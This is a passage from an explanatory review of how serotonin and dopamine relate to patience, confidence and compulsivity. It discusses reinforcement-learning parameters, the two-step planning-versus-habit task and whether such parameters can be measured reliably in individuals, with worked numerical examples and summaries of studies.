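| 75%, one pellet | 3 s | 6.95 s | 7.89 s |
| 25%, one pellet | 3 s | 5.69 s | 5.67 s |
| 25%, three pellets | 3 s | 6.20 s | 6.19 s |
| 75%, one pellet | 6 s | 11.00 s | 12.23 s |
| 75%, one pellet | 2, 6 or 10 s | 13.51 s | 18.05 s |

A 25% chance of three pellets has the same average payoff as a 75% chance of one. If stimulating serotonin neurons raised γ, the weight given to later rewards, it should have raised the value of both options by the same amount. But stimulation made mice wait longer only when food was likely, and the effect was largest when they could not predict when the food would arrive.

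Miyazaki and colleagues therefore propose that serotonin raises the animal's confidence that food will come. In their model a mouse starts with some belief that the trial will pay, and loses confidence as time passes without food. In terms of odds,

odds now = starting odds × S

where S is the chance that food, if it is coming, would not have arrived yet. Suppose the delay is 2, 6 or 10 seconds and the mouse has waited 7, so that S is one third. A 75% chance means starting odds of 3 to 1, which have now fallen to 1 to 1, or 50%. If serotonin had tripled the starting odds, the mouse would still be 75% confident. When food always comes at 6 seconds, S drops to nearly zero soon afterwards, and extra confidence at the start makes little difference. When only a quarter of trials pay, the same tripling raises confidence at 7 seconds from 10% to 25%, which may be too little to keep the mouse there.

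The effect also depends on where the serotonin goes. In a follow-up, *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* (2020), the group stimulated serotonin fibres in separate target areas. Stimulation in the orbitofrontal cortex lengthened waiting nearly as much as stimulation of the raphe. Stimulation in the medial prefrontal cortex lengthened waiting only when the timing of the reward was uncertain, and stimulation in the nucleus accumbens did not lengthen it. A single discount factor for the whole brain would not predict these differences.

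In all these tasks, waiting means keeping still with the nose in a food port, so the results also fit the theory that serotonin simply inhibits behaviour. Taira and colleagues tested this by also training mice to press a lever up to 64 times for the same food. Activating the serotonin neurons lengthened waiting in all eight mice tested but had no clear effect on how long they pressed. Inhibiting the neurons shortened waiting but made no difference to how long other mice pressed. Without stimulation, mice gave up waiting after about 15 seconds but pressed for about 49, so the delays in the lever task were long enough for a higher γ to have an effect.

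In a finer analysis, stimulated mice made slightly fewer and slower presses before first checking for food, which slightly favours the inhibition theory. But Neuroscience News' *Serotonin Promotes Perseverance* (2018) describes a foraging experiment in which activating serotonin neurons made mice persist longer at an active task. This is hard to explain if serotonin simply holds back movement.

### What else could look like patience?

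People and animals tend to approach when they expect a reward and hold back when they expect a punishment, even if holding back is the wrong response. Dayan and Huys (2008, 2009) propose that serotonin strengthens this inhibition. If so, serotonin should matter little when someone chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later, since either choice takes one button press and neither brings punishment. Schweighofer and colleagues' result is therefore harder to explain with this theory than the mice's waiting is.

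Serotonin could instead change how much reward an animal expects to lose by waiting. If the animal could earn rewards elsewhere at an average rate R, waiting d steps for a reward r is worth r − Rd. With R = 0.15, two units after ten steps are worth 0.5, so the agent takes one unit now, as does an agent that discounts at γ = 0.90. If an experimenter makes both rewards ten times larger on a few trials, too few to change R, the later reward is worth 20 − 1.5 = 18.5, and the first agent waits for it. The discounting agent still takes the immediate reward of 10, because it values the later one at 7.0.

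More serotonin would have to lower R, the average reward, to make people more patient. The early theory by Daw and colleagues seems to predict the opposite, because it holds that background serotonin represents the average reward.

Another possibility is that serotonin makes effort less of a deterrent, as Meyniel and colleagues (2016) argued from research in people. Studies in rats give this idea little support. Periche-Tomas and colleagues describe studies in which the antidepressants citalopram and fluoxetine, which raise serotonin, made rats press levers less. In a maze where rats weighed rewards against effort or delay, dopamine mattered for both kinds of decision, while serotonin mattered mainly for those about delay.

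A change in the sense of time would be especially hard to distinguish from a change in γ. If a delay of length d feels c times as long as it is, the value of a reward is multiplied by γ^(cd), which is the same as discounting with a factor of γᶜ. An agent with γ = 0.95 that feels every delay as twice its real length will choose almost exactly like one with γ = 0.90 and an accurate sense of time.

In *The Role of the Serotonergic System in Time Perception*, Akhmirov, Mitiureva and colleagues (2024) reviewed 60 papers, 50 of them on animals, and concluded that more serotonin activity seems to speed up the internal clock. In the simplest clock model, this would make delays feel longer and should reduce patience. But the review uses another model of timing to link impulsivity to a slower clock, and some of the findings fit neither model.

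The most recent theory gives serotonin a different job. According to Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, serotonin neurons signal how much discounted reward the animal can expect from its present situation. Recordings had suggested that these neurons respond to rewards, to punishments and to surprise, which is puzzling for a value signal. An earlier version, *Serotonin predictively encodes value* (2023), explains the pattern through adaptation, the tendency of a neuron to fire less after it has been firing:

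firing = (1 + A)v − Au

Here v is the value of the situation, u is a running average of the neuron's recent firing and A is the strength of adaptation. Firing cannot fall below zero. Suppose A is 1 and both value and firing have settled at 1. If a cue for reward raises v to 2, firing jumps to 3, then settles at 2. When the animal has eaten and v returns to 1, firing drops to 0 before it recovers.

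A punishment that lowers v to 0.5 silences the neuron at first. If u has fallen to 0.5 by the time the punishment ends, firing overshoots to 1.5. A neuron that signals value can therefore seem to respond to punishment.

Harkin and colleagues compared this model with older theories on recordings from mice, and it usually predicted the activity several times better than the closest rival. Other data also support the model. Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida (2015), in *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales*, recorded from 23 neurons that fired most to a cue for reward, less to a neutral cue and least to a cue for punishment. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* found that serotonin in the mouse striatum began to rise about two seconds before the animal consumed a reward, and that larger rewards led to more serotonin release.

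In Harkin and colleagues' theory, the discount factor γ determines the value v before the serotonin neurons respond to v. Serotonin would then reflect the discounted value but not set the discount rate, and stimulating the neurons might keep a mouse waiting by making its present situation seem better than it is. The theory does not specify how the signal affects behaviour. Miyazaki and colleagues' results are hard for the theory to explain, because stimulation had different effects on two offers with the same average value.

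The table sets out what each theory predicts for an agent that receives extra serotonin.

| What extra serotonin does | Choosing between a reward now and a larger one later | Working for a delayed reward | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises γ | More patient | Works longer | The effect is the same if both rewards are ten times larger |
| Inhibits action | Little change | Works less | The effect grows under threat of punishment |
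| Lowers the cost of time | More patient | Works longer, with less hurry | The effect fades if both rewards are ten times larger |
| Raises confidence in reward | Little change if payment is certain | Works longer if reward is likely | The effect depends on the odds and not on the average payoff |
| Makes the present situation seem better | Little change | Stays with the current activity | The agent also lingers where no delayed reward is due |
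| Makes delays feel shorter | More patient | Works longer | Judgements of elapsed time change too |

Increased confidence best explains the results from the waiting mice. A change in γ, in the cost of time or in the sense of time could each explain the results from people with low tryptophan. Serotonin may have more than one of these effects, because it acts through many receptor types in many brain areas. An experimenter could test this by running all the tasks on the same animals with the same stimulation.

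### The drug studies taken together

The largest body of human evidence comes from *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Mkrtchian and colleagues. It pools 68 dopamine studies and 39 serotonin studies, all placebo-controlled experiments on healthy volunteers. The table gives the effect of *more* dopamine or serotonin in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

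| Measure | Dopamine | Serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning or sensitivity | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | No clear effect |
| Vigour of responding for reward | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) | No clear effect |
| Discounting of reward | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.35 (−0.67 to −0.02) |
| Punishment learning or sensitivity | No clear effect | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |
| All reward measures | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.02 (−0.33 to 0.36) |
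| All punishment measures | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.13) | 0.22 (−0.04 to 0.49) |

Serotonin also strengthened the tendency to hold back when facing punishment, by 0.36, in the six studies that tested the same people on and off the drug. These results give some support to both main theories. Serotonin made people discount later rewards less, as Doya proposed, and it affected responses to punishment, as Dayan and Huys would expect.

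The discounting result is fragile, however. Its confidence interval almost reaches zero, and it draws on fewer than ten studies, probably including the two from Doya's group described above. All of these studies tested delay rather than effort. Most of the serotonin studies in the meta-analysis lowered serotonin with tryptophan depletion, so the estimated effect of raising serotonin comes largely from reversing the sign of the effect of lowering it.

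Mkrtchian and colleagues applied the same reversal to every result from a drug that blocks or depletes a neuromodulator. Flipping the sign this way assumes that raising and lowering the neuromodulator have equal and opposite effects. They also flipped the results of some single low doses of dopamine drugs, because those doses probably have the opposite of the drugs' usual effect. Under this rule, the low dose of pramipexole that slowed learning in Huys and colleagues' data counts as evidence that more dopamine speeds up reward learning.

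When Mkrtchian and colleagues instead classed each drug by its usual action, dopamine's associations with reward learning and discounting became negligible. The combined result for all reward measures also changed, but the result for vigour did not. The biology behind the recoding is reasonable, but the case that dopamine improves reward learning in healthy people depends on that recoding. Tests also suggested publication bias in the overall result for dopamine and reward.

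The 0.26 for reward learning combines learning rate and reward sensitivity, which the models treat as separate parameters. Few studies reported fitted values for either, and those on dopamine showed no clear pattern in either. The few serotonin studies found a higher learning rate for punishment and a lower sensitivity to it. As with Brown and colleagues' depressed patients, this could be a trade-off between the two estimates, so serotonin may have changed only one of the parameters. The drug studies therefore support a link between dopamine and reward but don't show which parameter dopamine changes.

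Dopamine also affects patience. The meta-analysis found that its effect on discounting was very small, but *Dopamine and Temporal Discounting* (2025) found a larger one. In that study, a team led by Elke Smith and Jan Peters gave volunteers levodopa, which reduced impulsive choice by about 20% compared with placebo, according to a summary from idw, a German science news service. Mkrtchian and colleagues suggest that dopamine makes the larger reward more appealing while serotonin makes the delay matter less, but they could not separate the two effects in the choices they analysed.

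### Raising serotonin in people

Tryptophan depletion tests the effect of lowering serotonin. Lempert, Zaneski and colleagues (2026) tried to raise it in *Effects of dopamine and serotonin on persistence for delayed rewards in humans*. They gave 42 young adults the antidepressant escitalopram, levodopa and a placebo on separate occasions, and measured how long they kept waiting for rewards that would arrive at uncertain times. The researchers expected people to wait longer on escitalopram and give up sooner on levodopa.

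People waited longer on escitalopram, after adjustment for anxiety and session order. Levodopa had no effect in the main analysis, but in an exploratory analysis that controlled for age, it reduced persistence and made people move on sooner in a foraging game. The escitalopram result agrees with the mouse experiments and shows an effect of raising serotonin, which depletion studies cannot show. But the result depends on the adjustment, and higher confidence, a smaller penalty for time spent waiting and a higher γ would each make people wait longer for an uncertain reward.

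The levodopa results also suggest that choosing to wait and continuing to wait are partly separate. The drug made people more patient when they chose between rewards in advance (Smith and Peters), but not when they could give up at any moment (Lempert and colleagues). Someone could therefore have a normal γ on a questionnaire about money and still give up early in a queue.

Longer treatment may have different effects. *Conditioned versus innate effort-based tasks reveal divergence in antidepressant effect* reports that long-term escitalopram made male mice carry more nesting material, in contrast to a single treatment. The same mice made fewer high-effort responses for food, though they may just have been less hungry.

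A wrong serotonin level in a brain emulation would last as long as the emulation ran, so it would resemble months of treatment more than a single pill. Builders who relied on the single-dose experiments could therefore be wrong even about whether the emulated person would become more or less patient.

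## Is compulsion a shift from planning to habit?

Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash their hands for an hour while knowing they are clean. A change in patience or attitude to risk would not obviously explain this. OCD involves obsessions, which are unwanted, distressing thoughts, and compulsions, which are repetitive acts the person feels driven to perform. People with addictions or binge-eating disorder also keep doing things that conflict with their own goals.

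Compulsion has two main explanations. On the cognitive account, a compulsion is a misguided plan, such as washing to get rid of a frightening thought. On the habit account, a cue triggers a practised action regardless of what the action achieves, and the person may come up with the frightening thought afterwards to make sense of the urge.

Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction. Model-free control relies on stored values of past actions, as the basic learner does, while model-based control plans using a learned map of consequences. If compulsions are habits, compulsive people should rely less on model-based control.

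### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to separate the two kinds of control. On each trial, participants first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. On that screen they chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning, but the 70:30 split never changed.

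Trials where a reward follows a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands unexpectedly on blue and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed A. A planner reasons that blue now looks better and that B leads there more reliably, so becomes more likely to switch to B. After a common transition, both should repeat a rewarded choice.

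Daw and colleagues assumed that people compute both values and mix them:

Q = wQ(model-based) + (1 − w)Q(model-free)

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure habit learner. In the trial above, if every value starts at 0.5 and α is 0.5, the win on blue raises the value of the winning symbol to 0.75. The best option on blue is then worth 0.75, and the best on pink is still worth 0.5. The planner values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The habit learner credits the win directly to A, which rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5.

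With w = 0.39, the mixed values are 0.68 for A and 0.57 for B, so this person still leans towards A. The table gives the chance of choosing A again if β is 5.

| w | After a reward and a common transition | After a reward and a rare transition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Many studies calculate a model-based score without fitting the full model. They use the difference between these two columns, together with the opposite difference after unrewarded trials. The more the type of transition changes the effect of a reward, the higher the score. The model-free score is the overall tendency to repeat rewarded choices.

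Daw and colleagues' 17 healthy volunteers showed both planning and habit. Their median w was 0.39, and half of them had values between 0.29 and 0.59. The mixed model fitted the group better than a pure planning or pure habit model.

### Compulsivity in the general population

Early patient studies found weak model-based control in OCD, drug addiction and binge-eating disorder. But other researchers then found it in social anxiety disorder and schizophrenia, which suggested that it might accompany mental illness in general.

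In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) tested this by measuring symptoms in the general population instead of comparing diagnoses. In their first experiment, 548 people recruited online did the two-step task and filled in questionnaires. People with more OCD symptoms were less model-based, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.049). Depression and anxiety were not related to how model-based people were.

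In the second experiment, 1,413 participants completed nine questionnaires. Higher scores for OCD, eating disorders, alcohol addiction and impulsivity were each associated with weaker model-based control. Higher apathy scores were not, which suggests that trouble starting an action is a different problem from trouble stopping one, at least on this measure.

Because the questionnaires overlap heavily, Gillan and colleagues looked across all 209 questions for items that tended to go together. They found three dimensions, which they named anxious-depression, compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought, and social withdrawal. Only the second predicted weaker planning. Each standard deviation increase on that dimension was associated with a 17% lower model-based score, after adjustment for age, IQ and gender. Model-free scores were unrelated to any of the symptoms.

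The 17% is a fraction of the average score, and it is small compared with how much people vary around that average. In *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning*, Donegan, Brown and colleagues (2023) assumed a correlation of 0.12 between planning and compulsivity when they calculated how many people they would need for a follow-up. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in planning between people. If both traits are normally distributed, someone one standard deviation above average in compulsivity has about a 55% chance of being a below-average planner, compared with 50% for someone of average compulsivity.

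Older participants in the 2016 study were less model-based than younger ones but had fewer symptoms on all nine questionnaires, so whatever weakens planning with age evidently doesn't make people compulsive.

Donegan and colleagues turned the task into a smartphone game, in which players choose between two containers of coloured balls and fire the ball they get at a diamond. Some balls are duds, and the chance that each colour works drifts over time. Of 5,005 players, 1,451 also completed the full set of questionnaires. Compulsivity was again associated with weaker planning, but the other two dimensions were not.

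But the result depended on details of the game. The link was clear when each container had a 70:30 mix of colours, but not significant when the mix was 80:20. It also appeared with one pattern of drifting payouts but not with the other. Donegan and colleagues suggest that compulsive people fall behind when transitions are less predictable because planning then takes more effort. That is plausible, but an effect this sensitive to small changes in the game is hard to treat as a measurement of a stable trait.

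### Patients and daily life

If weak planning causes OCD, people diagnosed with OCD should plan poorly. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* (Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues, 2020) tested 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Weaker planning was associated with a high score on a compulsivity dimension, whatever the diagnosis, but not with an OCD diagnosis. This supports the dimensional approach and means that the two-step task would be of little use for diagnosing OCD.

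Planning in OCD also seems to depend on whether rewards or losses are at stake. Voon and colleagues (2015), in *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance*, used one version of the task with rewards and another with losses. Patients with OCD were less model-based than healthy volunteers when playing for rewards, but shifted towards planning when trying to avoid losses. A general inability to plan would have lowered w in both versions.

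Two recent studies followed people outside the laboratory. For *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity*, Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues (2026) asked 179 people about a compulsion they had, three times a day for six weeks. Some tracked typical OCD behaviours such as checking or cleaning, some binge eating, and some compulsive phone-checking. About a third had a diagnosis.

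In all three groups, the time people spent on the compulsion rose and fell mainly with their urge to do it. Its association with urges was about three times as strong as with obsessive thoughts and four times as strong as with anxiety. Urges also weakly predicted the compulsion at the next prompt, five hours later, while obsessive thoughts and anxiety did not.

Teckentrup and colleagues read this as support for the habit account. The result fits incentive salience about as well, since cues can trigger wanting too. Five-hour gaps are also too long to rule out the cognitive account. Teckentrup and colleagues cite a study that tracked OCD patients second by second and found that urges built up before a mental compulsion and fell within about a minute after it. If a compulsion brings relief that quickly, patients could easily be performing it deliberately to get that relief.

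Among the 143 participants who played the planning game, scores showed no relation to the time spent on compulsions. But a study of this size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.12.

In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people eight times a day for a week whether they had given in to a desire. People gave in more often to stronger desires and less often to desires that conflicted with a goal. A person's w did not predict their responses. More compulsive people reported more desires and more conflicts, but they were not detectably more likely to give in. So there is still no direct evidence that people with a low w in the laboratory behave more compulsively from day to day.

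### What does a low score mean?

w is a ratio, and a ratio can fall for two reasons. Suppose that planning influences someone's choices with a strength of 2 and stored values with a strength of 3, so w = 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. If the influence of planning halves to 1, w falls to 0.25. If the influence of stored values doubles to 6, w also falls to 0.25. Only the second person has stronger habits.

Gillan and colleagues' data point to the first case, because compulsivity was associated with weaker planning but not with stronger model-free control. In the smartphone game, more compulsive players scored lower on both planning and model-free control. That looks more like general inattention, which would weaken both and could leave w unchanged. These players were also slightly worse at hitting the diamond, which is unrelated to choosing between containers.

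The model-free score may not measure habit. The standard test for a habit is devaluation, in which researchers train a person to perform an action, make its reward worthless and see whether the person keeps doing it. According to Gillan and colleagues, weak model-based control predicts that people will keep going, but the model-free score doesn't. Habits also take a lot of repetition to form, whereas the model-free score on the two-step task reflects how people respond to the last few trials.

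A more basic objection is that the apparent habit learners may be planners who misunderstood the task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. An early report of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), describes two versions of the instructions, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, that both explained why participants sometimes ended up in the wrong place.

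The worked trial shows how planning with a wrong map can look like habit. Suppose that after the surprise trip to blue, the participant decides that the rules have changed, and that A now leads to blue 60% of the time and B only 40%. Planning with this map gives A a value of 0.65 and B a value of 0.60. The participant therefore repeats A, as a habit learner would, but chooses it by planning. Donegan and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study by Konovalov and Krajbich, in which people classed as model-free looked back and forth more before choosing, which one would not expect of someone acting out of habit.

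The opposite error is also possible. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that model-free strategies can look like planning in some versions of the task. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) warns that small changes in the design alter what each strategy predicts. One risky change is to let one second-stage screen give better rewards than the other. The smartphone game did this in both of its reward patterns, with the two colours working about 85% and 75% of the time in one, and about 77% and 50% in the other. Players seemed more model-based with the wider gap, and only that pattern showed no link with compulsivity. Some of the apparent planning may have been an artefact of the unequal rewards.

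Misunderstanding the task could even produce the difference between patients and healthy people. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) had people start the task with no instructions. Only a minority worked out how to plan, and model-based control rose quickly once the researchers explained its structure. Their data suggest that patients with OCD differ less from healthy people after a full explanation, although 46 patients are too few to be sure.

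Defenders of the link with compulsivity have several replies:

- Gillan and colleagues made participants pass a comprehension test before they could start, and adjusted for IQ.
- The smartphone game shows the contents of both containers on the screen throughout, so players do not have to learn or remember the map. Compulsive players still planned less.
- In a study by Patzelt and colleagues, larger rewards made everyone more model-based but did not change the association with compulsivity, so it probably isn't just a lack of effort.
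- The theory needs only weak planning. Guo, Neo and McNaughton (2026), in *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, describe reduced model-based control as possibly allowing a relative shift towards habit. Ordinary habits could then take over without being any stronger than other people's.

These replies make it unlikely that compulsive people simply fail to follow the instructions. They provide less evidence that habit takes over when planning is weak. The second reply is also weaker than it looks, because seeing what is in a container doesn't guarantee that a player uses that information correctly.

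### A poor map or a poor referee

A person could have an accurate model of a task and still fail to use it at the right time. According to theories of arbitration, the brain tracks how reliable the predictions of the planning and habit systems have been and shifts control toward the more reliable one. Planning dominates when stored values have become unreliable, while habit, which relies on those values, takes over when the world is stable and planning isn't worth the effort. On this view, w, the weight given to planning, changes with circumstances rather than being a fixed trait. Daw and colleagues treated it as constant because their task was designed to keep the balance roughly steady.

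Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Disorders of compulsivity*, used a task that changes which system works best. On some trials only coins of one colour counted, and the colour varied, so people had to plan. On others every colour counted, and people could rely on which choices had been rewarded before. The researchers fitted a model-based and a model-free learner to each person's choices and counted how often the model-based one fitted better.

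| Share of choices better explained by planning | One colour counts | All colours count |
|---|---|---|
| 19 patients with alcohol use disorder | 51% | 45% |
| 19 matched healthy people | 58% | 34% |

The healthy group changed strategy by 24 percentage points and the patients by only 6. Patients planned too little when planning was the best strategy and too much when it wasn't. A simple shift to habit explains why they planned too little, but not why they planned too much. The 30 patients with OCD also planned less than their controls when one colour counted, and switched between strategies more often when all colours counted.

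This is suggestive evidence for faulty arbitration, but the groups were small and all the patients were on medication. The paper is also inconsistent about whether 20 depressed patients shared part of the problem. The researchers inferred arbitration from switches between the fitted learners, which noisy choices could also affect.

Dück, Wüllhorst and colleagues (2024), in *On the effects of impulsivity and compulsivity on neural correlates*, found signs of a poor map instead. They recorded brain waves from 238 people during the two-step task. One wave, the P3, starts about 0.3 seconds after feedback and is thought to reflect a person updating their picture of the situation. After rare transitions, prediction errors affected this wave less in more compulsive people, as if they were not using those trials to revise what they knew. But their choices were no less model-based than other people's.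 If the true correlation between compulsivity and model-based choice were 0.12, a study of this size would miss it slightly more than half the time, so the null result is weak evidence against a link. The researchers tested many effects, so the brain-wave result needs replication.

The two faults would need different repairs in a brain emulation. Missing synapses could damage the map itself, while an error in whatever signals reliability would leave the map intact but give control to the wrong system. Either fault could lower w in the two-step task, but so could the emulated person misreading the instructions.

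### What dopamine does to planning

Drug studies suggest that more dopamine raises w, shifting control away from the model-free system. The opposite might be expected if dopamine carries the prediction errors that train stored values, because more of it could then strengthen model-free control.

*Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior* (Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan, 2012) reports that healthy volunteers made more model-based choices when they took levodopa than when they took a placebo. *Dopamine selectively remediates 'model-based' reward learning* (Sharp and colleagues, 2016) reports that patients with Parkinson's disease were markedly less model-based than healthy people when off medication, and that medication corrected this. Neither the disease nor the medication affected model-free learning.

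*L-DOPA reduces model-free control of behavior by attenuating the transfer of value to action* (Kroemer et al., 2019), a later study of volunteers, found that levodopa weakened the effect of reward on the next choice but strengthened planning only in people with a large working memory. In the ratio above, either raising the influence of planning from 2 to 3 or lowering the influence of stored values from 3 to 2 brings w to 0.5. The three studies therefore agree that dopamine shifts the balance towards planning, but not on how it does so.

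Working memory may be part of the explanation, because planning requires holding several possibilities in mind. Sharp and colleagues found that patients with better working memory were more model-based. Another possibility is that dopamine's prediction errors are not purely model-free. When Daw and colleagues scanned their volunteers, error signals in the ventral striatum reflected both model-based and model-free predictions, and the model-based influence was stronger in people who planned more. The brain might therefore use its model of the task to train its stored values. However, the scanner measured blood oxygen, which reflects many things besides dopamine.

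These results are a problem for the simplest version of the habit theory. If weak planning were enough to cause compulsions, untreated Parkinson's disease should cause them, but compulsive gambling and eating appear mainly in patients who take dopamine drugs, which ought to improve their planning. Agonists, the drugs most suspected of causing these compulsions, may act differently from levodopa. The theory's defenders could also say that weak planning is only one of several causes, but a low w can't be the whole cause.

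### Unequal memories for reward and punishment

Sakai and colleagues (2022) explain OCD without a weak planner. Their paper is *Memory trace imbalance in reinforcement and punishment systems can reinforce implicit choices leading to obsessive-compulsive behavior*. It starts from the problem of delayed outcomes. When something good or bad happens, the brain has to work out which earlier action to credit or blame. Many learning models solve this with a memory trace, a marker that each action leaves behind and that fades with time. If the trace keeps a fraction ν of its strength at each step, a prediction error δ that arrives k steps after an action changes the action's value in proportion to

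νᵏδ

In Sakai and colleagues' model, ν sets the length of the eligibility trace and can differ between positive and negative prediction errors. Compulsive behavior develops when the trace is long for positive errors and short for negative ones.

A simplified example shows why. Someone has an intrusive thought and reacts to it instead of letting it pass. Distress builds over the next two steps, with a prediction error of −1 at each. At the third step, a ritual brings relief, with an error of +1.5. The errors total −0.5, so the person would have done better not to react. The table shows how much credit or blame reaches the original reaction.

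| ν for positive errors | ν for negative errors | From the distress | From the relief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.44 | +0.77 | −0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.39 | +0.04 | −0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.39 | +0.77 | +0.38 |

The reaction brings on the obsession, and the ritual ends it. With equal traces, long or short, the person learns not to react. With unequal traces, the reaction gets most of the credit for the relief and little of the blame for the distress, so each cycle makes the next more likely. The person may know the ritual is pointless and still repeat it, because this learning doesn't use their internal model of the world.

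The model also suggests why behavioural therapy helps. Therapists expose patients to whatever triggers the obsession and help them resist performing the ritual. In the example, this removes the +1.5 and leaves a total of −0.39, so the reaction weakens.

Sakai and colleagues tested the idea with a task in which some outcomes arrive immediately and others only after further choices. Patients with OCD had strongly unequal fitted traces, and healthy people with more obsessive-compulsive tendencies tended to show the same imbalance. Traces were closer to balanced in patients taking drugs that boost serotonin. Sakai and colleagues conclude that the drugs restore the balance, but patients were not randomly assigned to the drugs, so those taking them may have differed in other ways.

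An earlier experiment makes the claim about serotonin more credible. In *Serotonin affects association of aversive outcomes to past actions* (2009), Tanaka and colleagues changed volunteers' tryptophan levels. At low serotonin, people were slower to learn which action had led to a delayed punishment, and those with more tryptophan in their blood had longer fitted traces for punishment. Here serotonin determines how far back people look for the cause of a bad outcome, whereas in Doya's proposal it determines how far ahead they look for a good one.

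The habit theory has its own explanation of how the drugs work. *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders*, a review, suggests that they reduce anxiety and the impact of punishment. Because stress encourages habits, this would make it easier to act on goals. As evidence, the review cites a non-randomised study in which patients on these drugs were better at goal-directed learning, and experiments in which lowering tryptophan made healthy people less model-based. But other drugs that reduce anxiety, such as benzodiazepines, do not seem to help in OCD.

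The two theories may be compatible. *Opponent learning with different representations in the cortico-basal ganglia pathways* (2023) points out that unequal traces alone should not lower the estimate of model-based control, so Sakai and colleagues' model leaves the two-step results unexplained. The paper proposes an agent that learns about rewards using a forecast of which situations tend to follow one another, and about punishments using a separate stored value for each situation. Through the forecast, a reward also raises the value of earlier situations, while a punishment affects only situations close to where it happened.

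In simulations, this agent fell into the obsessive loop and had a lower fitted w than an agent that used the forecast for both. It could also reproduce the patients' choices in the delayed-outcome task. If this model is right, a low w in OCD reflects a difference between how people learn from reward and from punishment, and need not reflect a shift from planning to habit. Giving the same patients both tasks before and after they start a serotonin drug, with a placebo group, would show whether the two abnormalities change together.

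## Can the parameters be measured in one person, and measured again?

Testing patients before and after they start a drug is informative only if someone who hasn't changed gets roughly the same score twice. Most studies so far have compared groups, where errors in individual scores largely average out, but a doctor following one patient can't rely on that averaging.

Researchers who want to measure a parameter in one person need answers to four questions:

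- Identifiability: could any amount of data from the task single out one value of the parameter?
- Recovery: when researchers simulate choices with known parameters, does fitting the model return them?
- Stability over time: do people get similar values when they repeat the task?
- Agreement between tasks: does a person with a high learning rate in one task also have a high one in another?

A yes to one of these doesn't imply a yes to the next.

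### Numbers that choices cannot separate

In the slot-machine example, halving the reward sensitivity (σ) had the same effect on choices as halving the inverse temperature (β). That was not a coincidence of the numbers. Let q be the value that an agent with σ = 1 would have stored after the same choices and rewards. If another agent's value Q equals σq before a trial, then its value after the trial is

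Q + α(σr − Q) = σ[q + α(r − q)]

which is again σ times the first agent's value. If both agents start from zero, this holds on every trial. The softmax rule multiplies Q by β, so choices depend on βσq, and only the product of β and σ matters. Nobody could distinguish an agent with β = 4 and σ = 0.5 from one with β = 2 and σ = 1, however many trials they played.

A nonzero starting value removes the problem in principle. Suppose both agents expect 0.5 from each machine, have α = 0.5 and win 1 on machine A. The agent with σ = 1 raises its value for A to 0.75 and chooses A with probability 0.62. To the agent with σ = 0.5, the win is worth the 0.5 it expected, so its probability stays at 0.50. But the researcher has to know what people expected at the start, and those expectations matter less as people learn.

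Most studies therefore fix one of the two parameters and estimate the other, but they use different names for the estimated parameter. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) starts all values at zero and treats the remaining parameter as decision noise. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues, 2023) calls it reward sensitivity but notes that it also captures randomness. So one study could report a change in reward sensitivity and another a change in decision noise when both had measured the same thing.

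Including punishments, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did, helps because β multiplies both reward and punishment sensitivity, so it cancels out of their ratio. Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023) used this kind of comparison in *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*. People who felt more anxious during the task were more sensitive to an unpleasant noise relative to a reward, and the pattern held in a second sample of more than 600 people.

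The learning rate α and the reward sensitivity σ also trade off, but only early in learning. If an agent starts from zero and is rewarded on n plays in a row, its learned value is close to nασ while nα is small, so its early choices depend mainly on the product of α and σ. This is why the slow learner and the insensitive learner in the discussion of anhedonia had similar values after five plays but very different ones after 40. More practice separates the effects of the two parameters, unless the odds of reward keep drifting or each option appears only a few times.

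The learning rate is also hard to estimate in people who choose almost at random. At β = 0, learning has no effect on choice, so every value of α fits equally well. Patients with apathy chose more randomly in Gilmour and colleagues' study, so their learning rates may be among the hardest to measure.

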